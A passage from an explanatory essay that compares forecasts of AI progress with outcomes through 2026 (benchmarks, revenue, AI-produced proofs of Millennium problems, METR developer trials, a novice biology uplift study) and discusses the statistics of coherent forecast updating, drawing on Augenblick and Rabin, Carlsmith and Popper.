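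The written explanations are more informative about the misses. On Cybench, many respondents thought AI companies would hesitate to report high scores, because these might suggest that their models were dangerous. Others said only that the problems were hard, and they didn't extend the existing trend. On SWE-bench Verified, some argued that scores usually climb quickly once a benchmark is partly solved. But the median forecast of 88% was high for a single model, since the many models Epoch AI had tested had together solved only 87% of the problems.

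Respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise the official risk levels of its models. They gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and only 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. A model could qualify for the higher weapons risk level either by inventing truly new threats or by giving real help to people with only basic training. Many respondents had reasoned that AI wouldn't invent such threats, but respondents underestimated how soon models would give that help.

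The revenue forecasts had the largest error, partly because the survey used an outdated starting value, OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true combined figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Tripling the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion, which was still too low, because revenue grew about 4.8-fold.

Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 made bolder benchmark forecasts than the rest, but they were no more accurate overall. A person can expect fast progress on benchmarks and still think human-level AI is decades away, if they believe benchmarks measure only a small part of what human workers do. Accurate benchmark forecasts are therefore weak evidence that a forecaster's date for human-level AI is right.

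### The expert panel's forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel began its regular surveys in summer 2025, several months after the AI Digest survey. Its members also forecast results on FrontierMath, along with LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult competitive programming problems. Todd, who joined the panel that August, has published his own forecasts and compared them with the rest.

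He was more optimistic than most of the panel, expecting the best FrontierMath score to reach 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score had already reached about 40% by the end of 2025, and it reached 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro he expected 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average forecasts of experts, superforecasters and the public, but a model scored 53% a year before that date.

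The median respondent to the AI Digest survey had expected a score of 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025. Most panellists expected less than Todd's 32%, even though they answered later and their forecasts covered an extra year. The panellists had stronger credentials on average, but the AI Digest's readers expected faster progress and were right on this benchmark.

Todd makes the panel's time-horizon forecasts look slightly worse than they were. He writes that most people expected an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, and that AI reached that in April. The Forecasting Research Institute gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes, which passed only the public's median.

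Even so, the panel had expected much slower growth. The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Within three weeks, METR's new result showed more than four fifths of the increase the median expert had expected by the end of December.

### Mathematics

Mathematics produced the widest gap between forecast and outcome. According to Todd, the median forecast in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey was that AI would solve a famous open problem around 2054. He gives as an example any of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000. In September 2026, 21 months after the survey, OpenAI claimed to have solved one of them.

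A median that is 28 years too late does not by itself show how unlikely the researchers thought an early solution was. If a forecaster gives the problem the same chance of being solved in every year that it remains unsolved, and a 50% chance of being solved within 29 years, then the chance of a solution within the first 1.75 years is 1 − 2^(−1.75/29), or about 4%. A solution that early would carry 4.6 bits of surprise, which is between the experts' and the superforecasters' surprise at Olympiad gold.

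Forecasters who followed AI closely weren't much better. Todd gave a 7% chance of such a result by December 2027. He thought a model might do well on hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, but still lack the new ideas needed to solve an open problem. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, did predict success, but the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

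Whether the milestone has been met depends on how far mathematicians have checked the proofs. OpenAI's result concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how liquids and gases move. The prize problem is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly in three dimensions always stays smooth, or whether its speed in the equations can become infinite in a finite time. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) presents a proof that the smooth motion can break down. About 10,000 AI agents worked on it.

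The Clay Institute said on 11 September that the problem was apparently settled, but it has not finished its review and says it won't hurry. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, a solution must have been published for at least two years and be generally accepted before the institute will consider it for the prize. OpenAI has said it does not intend to claim the money.

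Mathematicians who spoke to NPR for *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believe that the proof is technically correct, but its 166 pages are so hard to follow that they have learned little from it. OpenAI also released a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check that each step of a proof follows from earlier ones. In October a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean version doesn't correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks the code probably contains a valid solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI says that its models may have found two different proofs. If so, a computer has checked the Lean proof, and mathematicians are still working through the written one.

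There is also a dispute about whether OpenAI answered the right question. In its proof, an outside force pushes the fluid. Clay's official statement of the problem allows this, but Howlett (2026), in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, calls it a controversial loophole. On 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic posted a paper claiming that the flow can break down without any outside force. Nobody else can fully check the claim because they haven't released a data file needed for a key step.

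The proof of a second Millennium problem has stronger verification. Also on 20 November, Alpöge released a proof, developed with Anthropic's Claude model, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. The organisation that develops Lean and the one that supports its mathematics library certified it the next day. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they ran several independent checking programs and confirmed that the code states the hypothesis correctly. No person has yet read the whole argument. In early December the Clay Institute still hadn't decided whether to award a prize, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

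The better-verified proof had more human help. Alpöge chose the approach, although Claude then made advances that went beyond his grasp of some of the mathematics. A forecaster who had required AI to work alone could reasonably refuse to count this proof. OpenAI credits its Navier–Stokes proof to an AI system, but mathematicians had already come close to a solution. Martin Hairer, one of the field's leading researchers, told NPR that everyone had expected this to be the next Millennium problem solved. AI researchers may therefore have been surprised partly because of their limited knowledge of mathematics, as well as their view of AI.

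OpenAI has since announced a proof concerning a third Millennium problem, which is about the foundations of a theory in particle physics, but it is withholding all 1,147 pages while a committee examines them. Even without that result, 2054 would look like a good median only if both of the other results had serious errors.

### Which groups came closest?

In October 2026, Todd ranked several groups by how well they had predicted the previous 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and the leaders of AI companies were, in his view, only slightly too optimistic. He suggests that readers could have done well by assuming that whatever those leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months. An advance that takes 18 months instead of six is a large error in timing, so "slightly" understates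 the leaders' optimism. They also rarely attach probabilities to their predictions, so they can't be scored in the same way as the other groups.

Revenue supports his claim that progress outran even bold expectations. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, predicted that the largest AI company would have annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, but Anthropic's was around $65 billion that month.

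Experts also beat superforecasters on AI in the 2022 tournament, which makes that part of Todd's ranking more credible. But the order may not last. In the spring 2026 survey, superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, whereas experts expected it by 2030. If AI continues to progress faster than forecast, the superforecasters will be more accurate on that question.

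Todd's comparison uses only about six numerical questions, and their outcomes are related. A model that is better at mathematical reasoning will score higher on FrontierMath and make more progress on open problems, and better programming helps with both LiveCodeBench Pro and METR's tasks. Todd says his own forecasts underestimated progress largely because he didn't know whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would continue. If most forecasters shared that doubt, it could have caused nearly all of the misses.

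He also scores his own forecasts, counting three within his intervals and two misses. The count leaves out his 7% estimate for a famous open problem, which he admits was badly wrong. Two of the three successes are forecasts for the end of 2026, more than two months after he wrote. To his credit, he reports his errors in detail, and most of them make his earlier views look too cautious.

Scoring forecasts before their deadlines introduces a further bias, because the pessimists' mistakes show up first. The best score on a benchmark can only go up, so a forecast of 32% by December 2026 fails as soon as any model scores well above that, but a forecast of 99% can't be proved wrong until the year is over. In the same way, a median of 2054 for a mathematical breakthrough can already look much too late, while a median of 2030 for human-level AI can't yet look too early.

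The AI Digest survey largely avoids this problem because all of its forecasts were for the end of 2025. Its respondents overestimated SWE-bench Verified scores and public concern about AI, but underestimated more of the other outcomes. Results also depend on what is measured. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that influential forecasts greatly overestimated how AI would perform on real research tasks inside OpenAI.

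## Where have experts expected too much of AI?

Some of the earliest forecasts of human-level AI were far too optimistic. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within 20 years. Machines still can't do this in 2026. Simon was describing what would be technically possible, and he expected people to keep an economic advantage for longer in work in rough, irregular surroundings. Robots still struggle with such work, so he had a good idea of what would be hard to automate but was badly wrong about the date.

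In November 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, as saying that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky said the magazine had misquoted him. The forecast was not typical of the field, since almost nobody in Michie's poll two years later expected human-level AI that soon.

### Radiologists and driverless cars

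In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, though he allowed it might take ten. Ten years later, hospitals still employ and train radiologists. Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* that American programmes offered a record number of radiology training places in 2025.

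Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis, and thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. AI programs can match radiologists at finding particular conditions in test images. But radiologists also perform procedures, advise other doctors and take responsibility for diagnoses, so a program that reads scans well doesn't replace them. Hinton's advice about training depended on a forecast about the whole occupation, but he had evidence about only one of its tasks.

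Companies made more precise promises about driverless cars.

| Who and when | Promise | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, 2012 | Ordinary people can use driverless cars within five years | Waymo, Google's former car project, opened fully driverless rides to the public in part of Phoenix in 2020 |
| Ford, 2016 | Cars without steering wheels or pedals in a ride service by 2021 | Ford missed the date, and its partner Argo AI closed in 2022 |
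| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla missed the date |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla started a small service in Austin in 2025, with a safety monitor in each car |

Driverless cars arrived later than promised. In 2026 Waymo uses them to carry paying passengers in several American cities. The people who made these promises also had cars to sell and investors to impress, so the promises are poor evidence of what they privately expected. And people remember predictions like these because they failed, so famous examples can't show how often experts expect too much. Experiments in which researchers collect forecasts before they know the result are better evidence.

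### Experienced programmers with AI tools

METR ran such an experiment between February and June 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The 16 developers had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude models.

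| Estimate | Effect of AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 39% shorter |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | 38% shorter |
| Forecast by the developers | 24% shorter |
| Developers' impression afterwards | 20% shorter |
| Measured | 19% longer |

The confidence interval for the measured slowdown is wide, from 2% to 39%, but every forecast lies far outside it. The outside experts knew the details of the experiment, and the researchers paid them more for more accurate forecasts.

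The developers were good at judging which tasks would take longest, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times whether or not they used AI. They specifically overestimated how much AI would help, even after many hours of using it.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers knew their code so well that AI had little to add, and the projects were large, averaging 1.1 million lines of code. The AI tools also lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking or cleaning up its output. Because they expected AI to help, they probably also used it on tasks where it didn't. Several of these conditions would not apply to someone starting a small project or working in unfamiliar code, so the trial doesn't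 show that AI slowed programmers in general.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. AI now appeared to reduce completion time by 18% for the returning developers (with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new ones (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). Both intervals include zero. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) also warn in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the data are unreliable, because more developers were refusing to take part if they might have to work without AI.

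Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part also told METR (2026) that they had left out some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Suppose AI halves the time for three of a developer's ten two-hour tasks and makes no difference to the other seven. It saves 3 hours out of 20, or 15%. If the developer withholds those three tasks, the experiment measures no saving. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to do tedious work without AI.

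An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), estimated a 6% speedup overall, but 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save a lot of time. The withheld tasks were probably similar to these, or more extreme. METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than it measured, but the follow-up can't show how much larger, or whether it came close to the 38% or 39% that experts had forecast for the first trial.

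METR has since tried giving everyone the same task, so nobody can choose what to submit. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains an AI model. Those using Anthropic's Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what users of the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This suggests newer models help more, at least on a task with one measurable goal. But nobody worked without AI, so we can't tell from the pilot how much either model helped.

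Self-reports are much more favourable. In early 2026 METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, and the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of how much AI multiplied the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. People may use AI for tasks it does quickly but that they wouldn't otherwise have thought worth doing, which would raise speed more than value.

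METR gives reasons to doubt even the lower figures. Its own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more measures of value. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated.

Large gains for individuals may also produce smaller gains for an organisation. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive, but its benchmark scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before.

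### Novices in a biology laboratory

AI should be able to help most easily with work done entirely on a computer, such as programming. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it could also help beginners with physical work. The study gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

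The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the results before they were known. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports the median forecasts.

| | Success with internet only | Success with internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
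| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the work but made the worst forecasts, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. The groups were small, so their ranking is uncertain, but it is the reverse of the ranking in the 2022 tournament, where specialists forecast AI progress better than superforecasters did.

The forecasters clearly overestimated how many beginners would succeed, but it is less clear that they overestimated the advantage AI would give. Four people succeeded with AI and five without it, and Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the nonprofit that ran the trial, notes that one or two lucky participants could have swung the result. The overall median forecasts were 12% without AI and 27% with it, which implies that AI would multiply the success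 rate by 2.25. Hong and colleagues combined evidence from all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the rate of completing the core ones by 1.32, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The forecasters' factor falls within that interval, near the top.

With such low success rates, the trial was too small to detect AI's effect reliably. Hong and colleagues calculate that even if AI had tripled the odds of success, they would have had only a 73% chance of detecting it. People with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks. In the cell-growing task, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet-only group, though even this difference fell just short of statistical significance. The results fit a modest benefit better than a large one.

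There are several possible reasons why AI models that had outperformed experts on written biology tests didn't help beginners more. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and Hong and colleagues suggest that novices lacked the knowledge to notice. A beginner also may not know what to ask, whereas the questions in written tests come from experts. Some techniques are easier to learn by watching, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Training the participants better might have helped them get more from the models, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for analysis. But people who used AI more were not significantly more successful at growing cells.

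The trial tested models from mid-2025, so it can't show how much the models of late 2026 would help. The forecasters had expected 27% success with AI from the 2025 models. After learning the result, their median forecast was 7% for a 2026 repeat and 11% for one in 2030. That is a very large revision after one small trial, and they may now be underestimating newer models. Active Site intends to repeat the experiment, which would test the new forecasts.

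### Why test scores run ahead of practical results

Since 2021, forecasts of scores on well-specified tests have more often been too low than too high, while AI's practical benefits have often fallen short of hopes. This is partly because a benchmark supplies all the information needed and its answers are marked automatically, so developers can practise on similar problems and see at once whether a change has helped. Ordinary work has requirements that nobody has written down. When Becker and colleagues had AI agents attempt tasks from some of the projects in their trial, the agents often got the main function right but left out documentation or important tests. Such work would pass a benchmark that checked only the main function, but the project's maintainers would send it back.

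Practical work can also require far more reliability than a test measures. In a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were at least as safe as American drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. So a car that does well in a demonstration may still be many years from a proven safety record.

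Even a reliable tool can take time to make an organisation more productive. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel Prize-winning economist, argued in Fortune that firms must also reorganise, make other investments and train their workers. He expects AI to make only 4.6% of tasks in the American economy more efficient.

The latest models still do better on tests than at real work. Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that scored highest on its capabilities index. One research group's tasks can't represent the whole economy, but they are a useful check on an index built from benchmarks.

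Experts can expect too much of AI even when a task is precisely defined. Chess has exact rules and a clear winner, yet in 1958 Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years, and no computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. More recently, the AI Digest's respondents overestimated the score AI would reach on SWE-bench Verified.

Revenue is the clearest exception on the practical side, because it depends on adoption yet beat even bold forecasts in 2026. But revenue measures what customers spend, not what they gain. In METR's first trial, AI slowed developers down, but they believed it had saved them time and tended to keep using Cursor. Such beliefs could make sales grow quickly for a while, though customers may also be paying for real benefits that the trials missed.

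Use of AI at work has also grown faster than expected. Todd reports that most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. That is already above Acemoglu's 4.6%, but his forecast was for tasks that AI makes more efficient, and AI can assist with a task without making it more efficient. Most forecasters also expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd says there has been none.

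## Why can't forecasters correct for surprise in advance?

A forecaster who knows that predictions of AI's test scores have more often been too low than too high might raise each new forecast by the size of the usual error. Learning from past errors makes sense, but once she has done so, she shouldn't still expect future news to raise her forecast on average. If she does expect that, her forecast is too low and she should raise it now.

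### Expected changes must cancel out

Suppose a forecaster called Ruth gives AI a 20% chance of reaching some milestone before a deadline. An AI company is about to publish test results. Ruth sees a 10% chance that they will be impressive enough to raise her forecast to 65%, and a 90% chance that they will be ordinary and lower it to 15%. On average, her forecast after the results will be

0.1 × 65% + 0.9 × 15% = 20%,

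which is her forecast now. This has to be so, because the probability of an event is the average of its probabilities after each possible piece of news, weighted by how likely that news is. If the sum had come to 25%, Ruth's beliefs would contradict each other.

Only the average change has to be zero. Ruth knows that her forecast will probably fall, but a likely small fall balances an unlikely large rise. She also knows that the typical size of the change, measured by its root mean square, is 15 percentage points.

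Now suppose the company publishes up to four rounds of results before the deadline, with the same odds each time. After the first impressive results, Ruth waits to see whether the milestone arrives.

| Round | Forecast before | After impressive results (10% chance) | After ordinary results (90% chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 65% | 15% |
| 2 | 15% | 60% | 10% |
| 3 | 10% | 55% | 5% |
| 4 | 5% | 50% | 0% |

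If Ruth made 1,000 independent forecasts like this, about 656 would fall to zero in four small steps. The other 344 would jump by 45 points, and 200 of those milestones would arrive. So Ruth would have made a large upward revision for every milestone that arrived, and in about two thirds of cases she would have made at least one small downward revision first.

Ruth was perfectly calibrated, because she gave each milestone a 20% chance and 20% of them arrived. Someone who looked only at the 200 arrivals would wrongly conclude that she always underestimates AI. A list of abilities that surprised experts therefore can't show that the experts were biased unless it also includes the abilities they thought possible that never appeared. Forecasting contests avoid this problem when the organisers choose the questions beforehand.

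### A test for moving too much or too little

Economists have turned the rule into a test of whether people revise their forecasts sensibly. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) measure a forecaster's uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the current probability. Uncertainty is therefore greatest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. They measure movement by squaring each change in the forecast and adding up the squares.

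When a forecast moves from *p* to *q*, the movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is

(*q* − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *q*(1 − *q*)] = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*).

The average of *q* must equal *p*, so the right-hand side averages zero. Expected movement therefore equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. Uncertainty is zero once everyone knows whether the event happened, so the expected total movement is the starting value of *p*(1 − *p*).

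For Ruth's 20% forecast, that total is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The first round contributes an average of 0.1 × 0.45² + 0.9 × 0.05² = 0.0225. Squaring gives large jumps more weight, so one jump of 45 points adds nine times as much movement as nine steps of 5 points.

Over many forecasts, too much movement suggests that people overreact to news or forget what they knew before it, while too little suggests that they underreact or cling to their first opinion. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, their forecasts moved 20% more than their gains in certainty justified. People whose forecasts moved a lot on one event tended to show the same pattern on others, which suggests a personal habit rather than chance.

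People may also misjudge how much a piece of news should change their minds. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in a controlled experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. If AI forecasters do the same, they change their minds too much over routine model releases and too little over a result like Minerva's on MATH. Neither the experiment nor the market data tested forecasts of AI.

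The test needs many forecasts. If Ruth's probability for one milestone falls to zero in four steps, her total movement is only 0.01, a sixteenth of what she should have expected, even though she made no mistake. Too much movement is easier to detect. A coherent forecaster who starts at 50% has less than a 5% chance of total movement above about 2.07, so nine swings between 25% and 75% would be strong evidence of overreaction. For their main test, Augenblick and Rabin recommend a total movement of at least 3, which would take about 19 independent forecasts like Ruth's.

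A forecaster who responds consistently to the news but misunderstands how AI research works will revise their forecasts by the right amount, so they can pass the test and still be badly wrong.

### Why a median date can drift

A median date that keeps moving in one direction, as the HLMI date in AI Impacts' surveys has, doesn't prove that the forecasters kept making the same mistake. The rule that a coherent forecaster should expect no change on average applies to her probabilities and her mean arrival date, but not to her median.

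Suppose Ruth thinks human-level AI has a 5% chance of arriving in any given year if it hasn't arrived already. Her mean arrival date is then the 20th year from now, and her median is the 14th. If the first year passes without it, which has a 95% chance of happening, both dates move one year later. If it arrives that year, which has a 5% chance, it comes 19 years before her mean and 13 years before her median.

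- Expected change in the mean: 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 19 = 0
- Expected change in the median: 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 13 = 0.3 years later

A median can also be expected to drift earlier. Imagine that Ruth gives human-level AI a 45% chance of arriving in 2030 and a 55% chance of arriving in 2060, so her median is 2060. Some test results have an 80% chance of raising the probability of 2030 to 51% and a 20% chance of lowering it to 21%. Her median moves to 2030 in the first case and stays at 2060 in the second, so it can only move earlier. Her mean, which starts in mid-2046, moves either 1.8 years earlier or 7.2 years later, and these changes average to zero when weighted by their probabilities. Real forecasts spread probability over many years, so their medians rarely jump this far, but they can still drift.

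Forecasters seldom publish a mean date, because any chance that human-level AI never arrives leaves the mean undefined. The probability they give for a fixed year, such as 2040, is easier to track, since a coherent forecaster can't expect that probability to rise or fall on average. But this rule describes one person's beliefs, so a survey's results can still drift if it asks different people each time.

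When a mean exists, its movement is hard to judge without knowing how uncertain the forecaster was at the start. Augenblick and Rabin show that the squared changes in the mean are expected to add up to the variance of the forecaster's initial distribution. If Ruth's standard deviation is 30 years, the expected total is 900, and a 13-year shift accounts for only 169 of it. If her standard deviation is five years, the expected total is only 25, so the same shift should make her doubt her original forecast.

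### Foreseeing your own reaction

Many people expect AI to improve quickly and are still shaken when they try a much better model. In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023) argues that people who can foresee such an experience changing their beliefs should change them now. He is writing about the risk that AI causes a catastrophe, but the reasoning applies equally to forecasts of AI's abilities.

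In his main example, someone gives an 80% chance that GPT-6, then a hypothetical model, will be "scary smart". They would put the risk of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their estimate today should therefore be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. But if they picture a scary smart model only vaguely, they may put the risk in that case at just 20%, which lowers their estimate today to 18%.

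Such a person could lose money on a bet. Suppose they agree that, if the model turns out scary smart, they will accept $30 for a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe. When they make the agreement, they think the ticket would be worth $20 in that situation. Once the scary smart model appears, they think the ticket is worth $50 but still have to sell it for $30.

Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake himself. In a 2021 report, he gave a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that the relevant kind of AI would exist by then. If the catastrophe required such AI, his estimates implied a risk of under 8% if that AI was built. When he imagined actually facing such machines, he expected to be far more worried than that, and he soon more than doubled his estimate.

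A forecaster can use the same reasoning to check a very low probability. To be coherent, they must assign at most a 1 in *x* chance to their probability ever growing *x*-fold. So anyone who gives human-level AI a 1% chance of arriving by 2030 should be at least 90% sure that no result will ever raise their estimate to 10%. Many people who give 1% probably wouldn't accept that.

A forecast can still be likely to rise. Carlsmith borrows an example from Katja Grace about a boat on a river. A passenger thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to be fatal, so the risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, the passenger will see a sign a mile downstream confirming this. The passenger is therefore 80% confident of seeing no sign and raising the estimated risk to 10%. Similarly, someone who thinks human-level AI depends on continued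 investment may expect their forecast to rise slightly each year that investment continues, and to drop sharply if it stops.

A forecaster who foresees a reaction should change the forecast in advance only if the reaction would be justified. A nervous flyer knows that a crash will seem more likely once the plane takes off, but shouldn't revise the odds beforehand. Carlsmith generally trusts his future self, who will have seen more evidence, so he thinks he should worry more now if he expects advanced AI to alarm him, and less if he expects it to reassure him. He also reports Grace's suggestion that people can hold only some of the relevant considerations in mind at once. If so, forecasts sometimes change without new evidence because the forecaster is thinking about different considerations.

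Carlsmith's advice helps people who have the relevant facts but haven't taken them seriously. It helps much less when someone has considered the possible results carefully but given them the wrong probabilities. In that case, he recommends admitting the error, even if the old forecast made the new one look very unlikely.

### How much to learn from past misses

Ruth already knows about past misses, so by Carlsmith's reasoning she should take them into account. But it is hard to decide how far to shift her forecasts, because there are few misses to learn from and, as in Todd's comparison, many of them may have the same cause.

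An invented calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose Ruth's forecasts have been three years too late on average. Before looking at her record, she had no idea whether she tended to be early or late, and thought any habitual error was probably about a year (a standard deviation of one year). Each miss also contains luck, with a standard deviation of two years. Her best correction is then

average miss × 1 / (1 + 4/*n*),

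where *n* is the number of independent misses. If the luck in *k* misses is correlated, they are worth only *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones, where *ρ* is the correlation between any two.

| Ruth's record | Equivalent independent misses | Best correction |
|---|---|---|
| One miss of three years | 1 | 0.6 years |
| Six misses averaging three years, correlation 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.8 years |
| Six independent misses averaging three years | 6 | 1.8 years |

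With a correlation of 0.6, even a thousand misses would provide less evidence than two independent ones. Ruth should correct more if she had good reason from the start to suspect a large bias. But if she shifts by the full three years after every three-year miss, she will mistake luck for bias and often overshoot, then have to shift back. The forecasters in the novice biology study may have overshot in this way after seeing its results.

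The right correction also depends on why the forecast missed. If scores on MATH jumped in 2022 partly because few researchers had tried the benchmark before, that cause disappears once every company trains for it. If progress sped up in 2024 and stays fast, forecasts based on the older trend will keep missing. Both causes can produce equally large misses, but only the second calls for a lasting correction.

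Forecasts have also missed in both directions. Always expecting more from AI would have improved most benchmark forecasts but made the forecasts for METR's first programming trial even worse. Forecasters have also responded to some of their errors. The Metaculus median for the first "general" AI system has already moved decades earlier, so anyone who moves it earlier again because the old forecasts were too pessimistic may be counting the same evidence twice.

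### Can anyone predict future knowledge?

A long record of independent forecasts would not answer a more basic objection: nobody can predict what researchers will discover. The philosopher Karl Popper made this argument in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) against theories, such as Marx's, that claim to have found the laws of history. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets it out in five steps, of which the first three matter here:

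1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper supports the second step by pointing out that people cannot learn tomorrow what they already know today. McDonough illustrates the argument with Thomas Malthus, who predicted that population growth would soon lead to mass starvation. Malthus could not have known how much later discoveries would increase the food supply. Popper's argument seems to rule out forecasts of human-level AI too, since building it would require new discoveries.

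Popper admitted that his short case for the second step was not a logical proof. He claimed to have a separate proof that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. In his preface, quoted in the blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?*, he says the argument rules out predicting history only to the extent that growing knowledge influences it, and that people can still predict that certain developments will follow under certain conditions.

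The argument is convincing for the content of a discovery. Anyone who could describe the training method behind the best model of 2030 in full detail would already have invented it. But a forecaster can predict how well that model will perform from past scores, spending and the number of people working on the problem, without knowing how the model works. The median respondent to the AI Digest survey came within a point of the best FrontierMath score for 2025 without knowing how to build the model that achieved it. Mathematicians expected Navier–Stokes to be the next Millennium problem solved, though none of them had the proof.

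The objection is also weaker against forecasts stated as probabilities. Ruth can forecast 20% without knowing what researchers will find, because she is estimating how likely they are to find what they need.

Popper identified a weakness in forecasts that extend a trend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains his distinction between a scientific law, which holds universally, and a trend, which may change or reverse when the conditions behind it change. Rising benchmark scores are a trend. At best they support a conditional forecast, for example, that scores will keep rising if investment does. To predict a date for human-level AI, a forecaster also has to estimate how likely the conditions are to hold.

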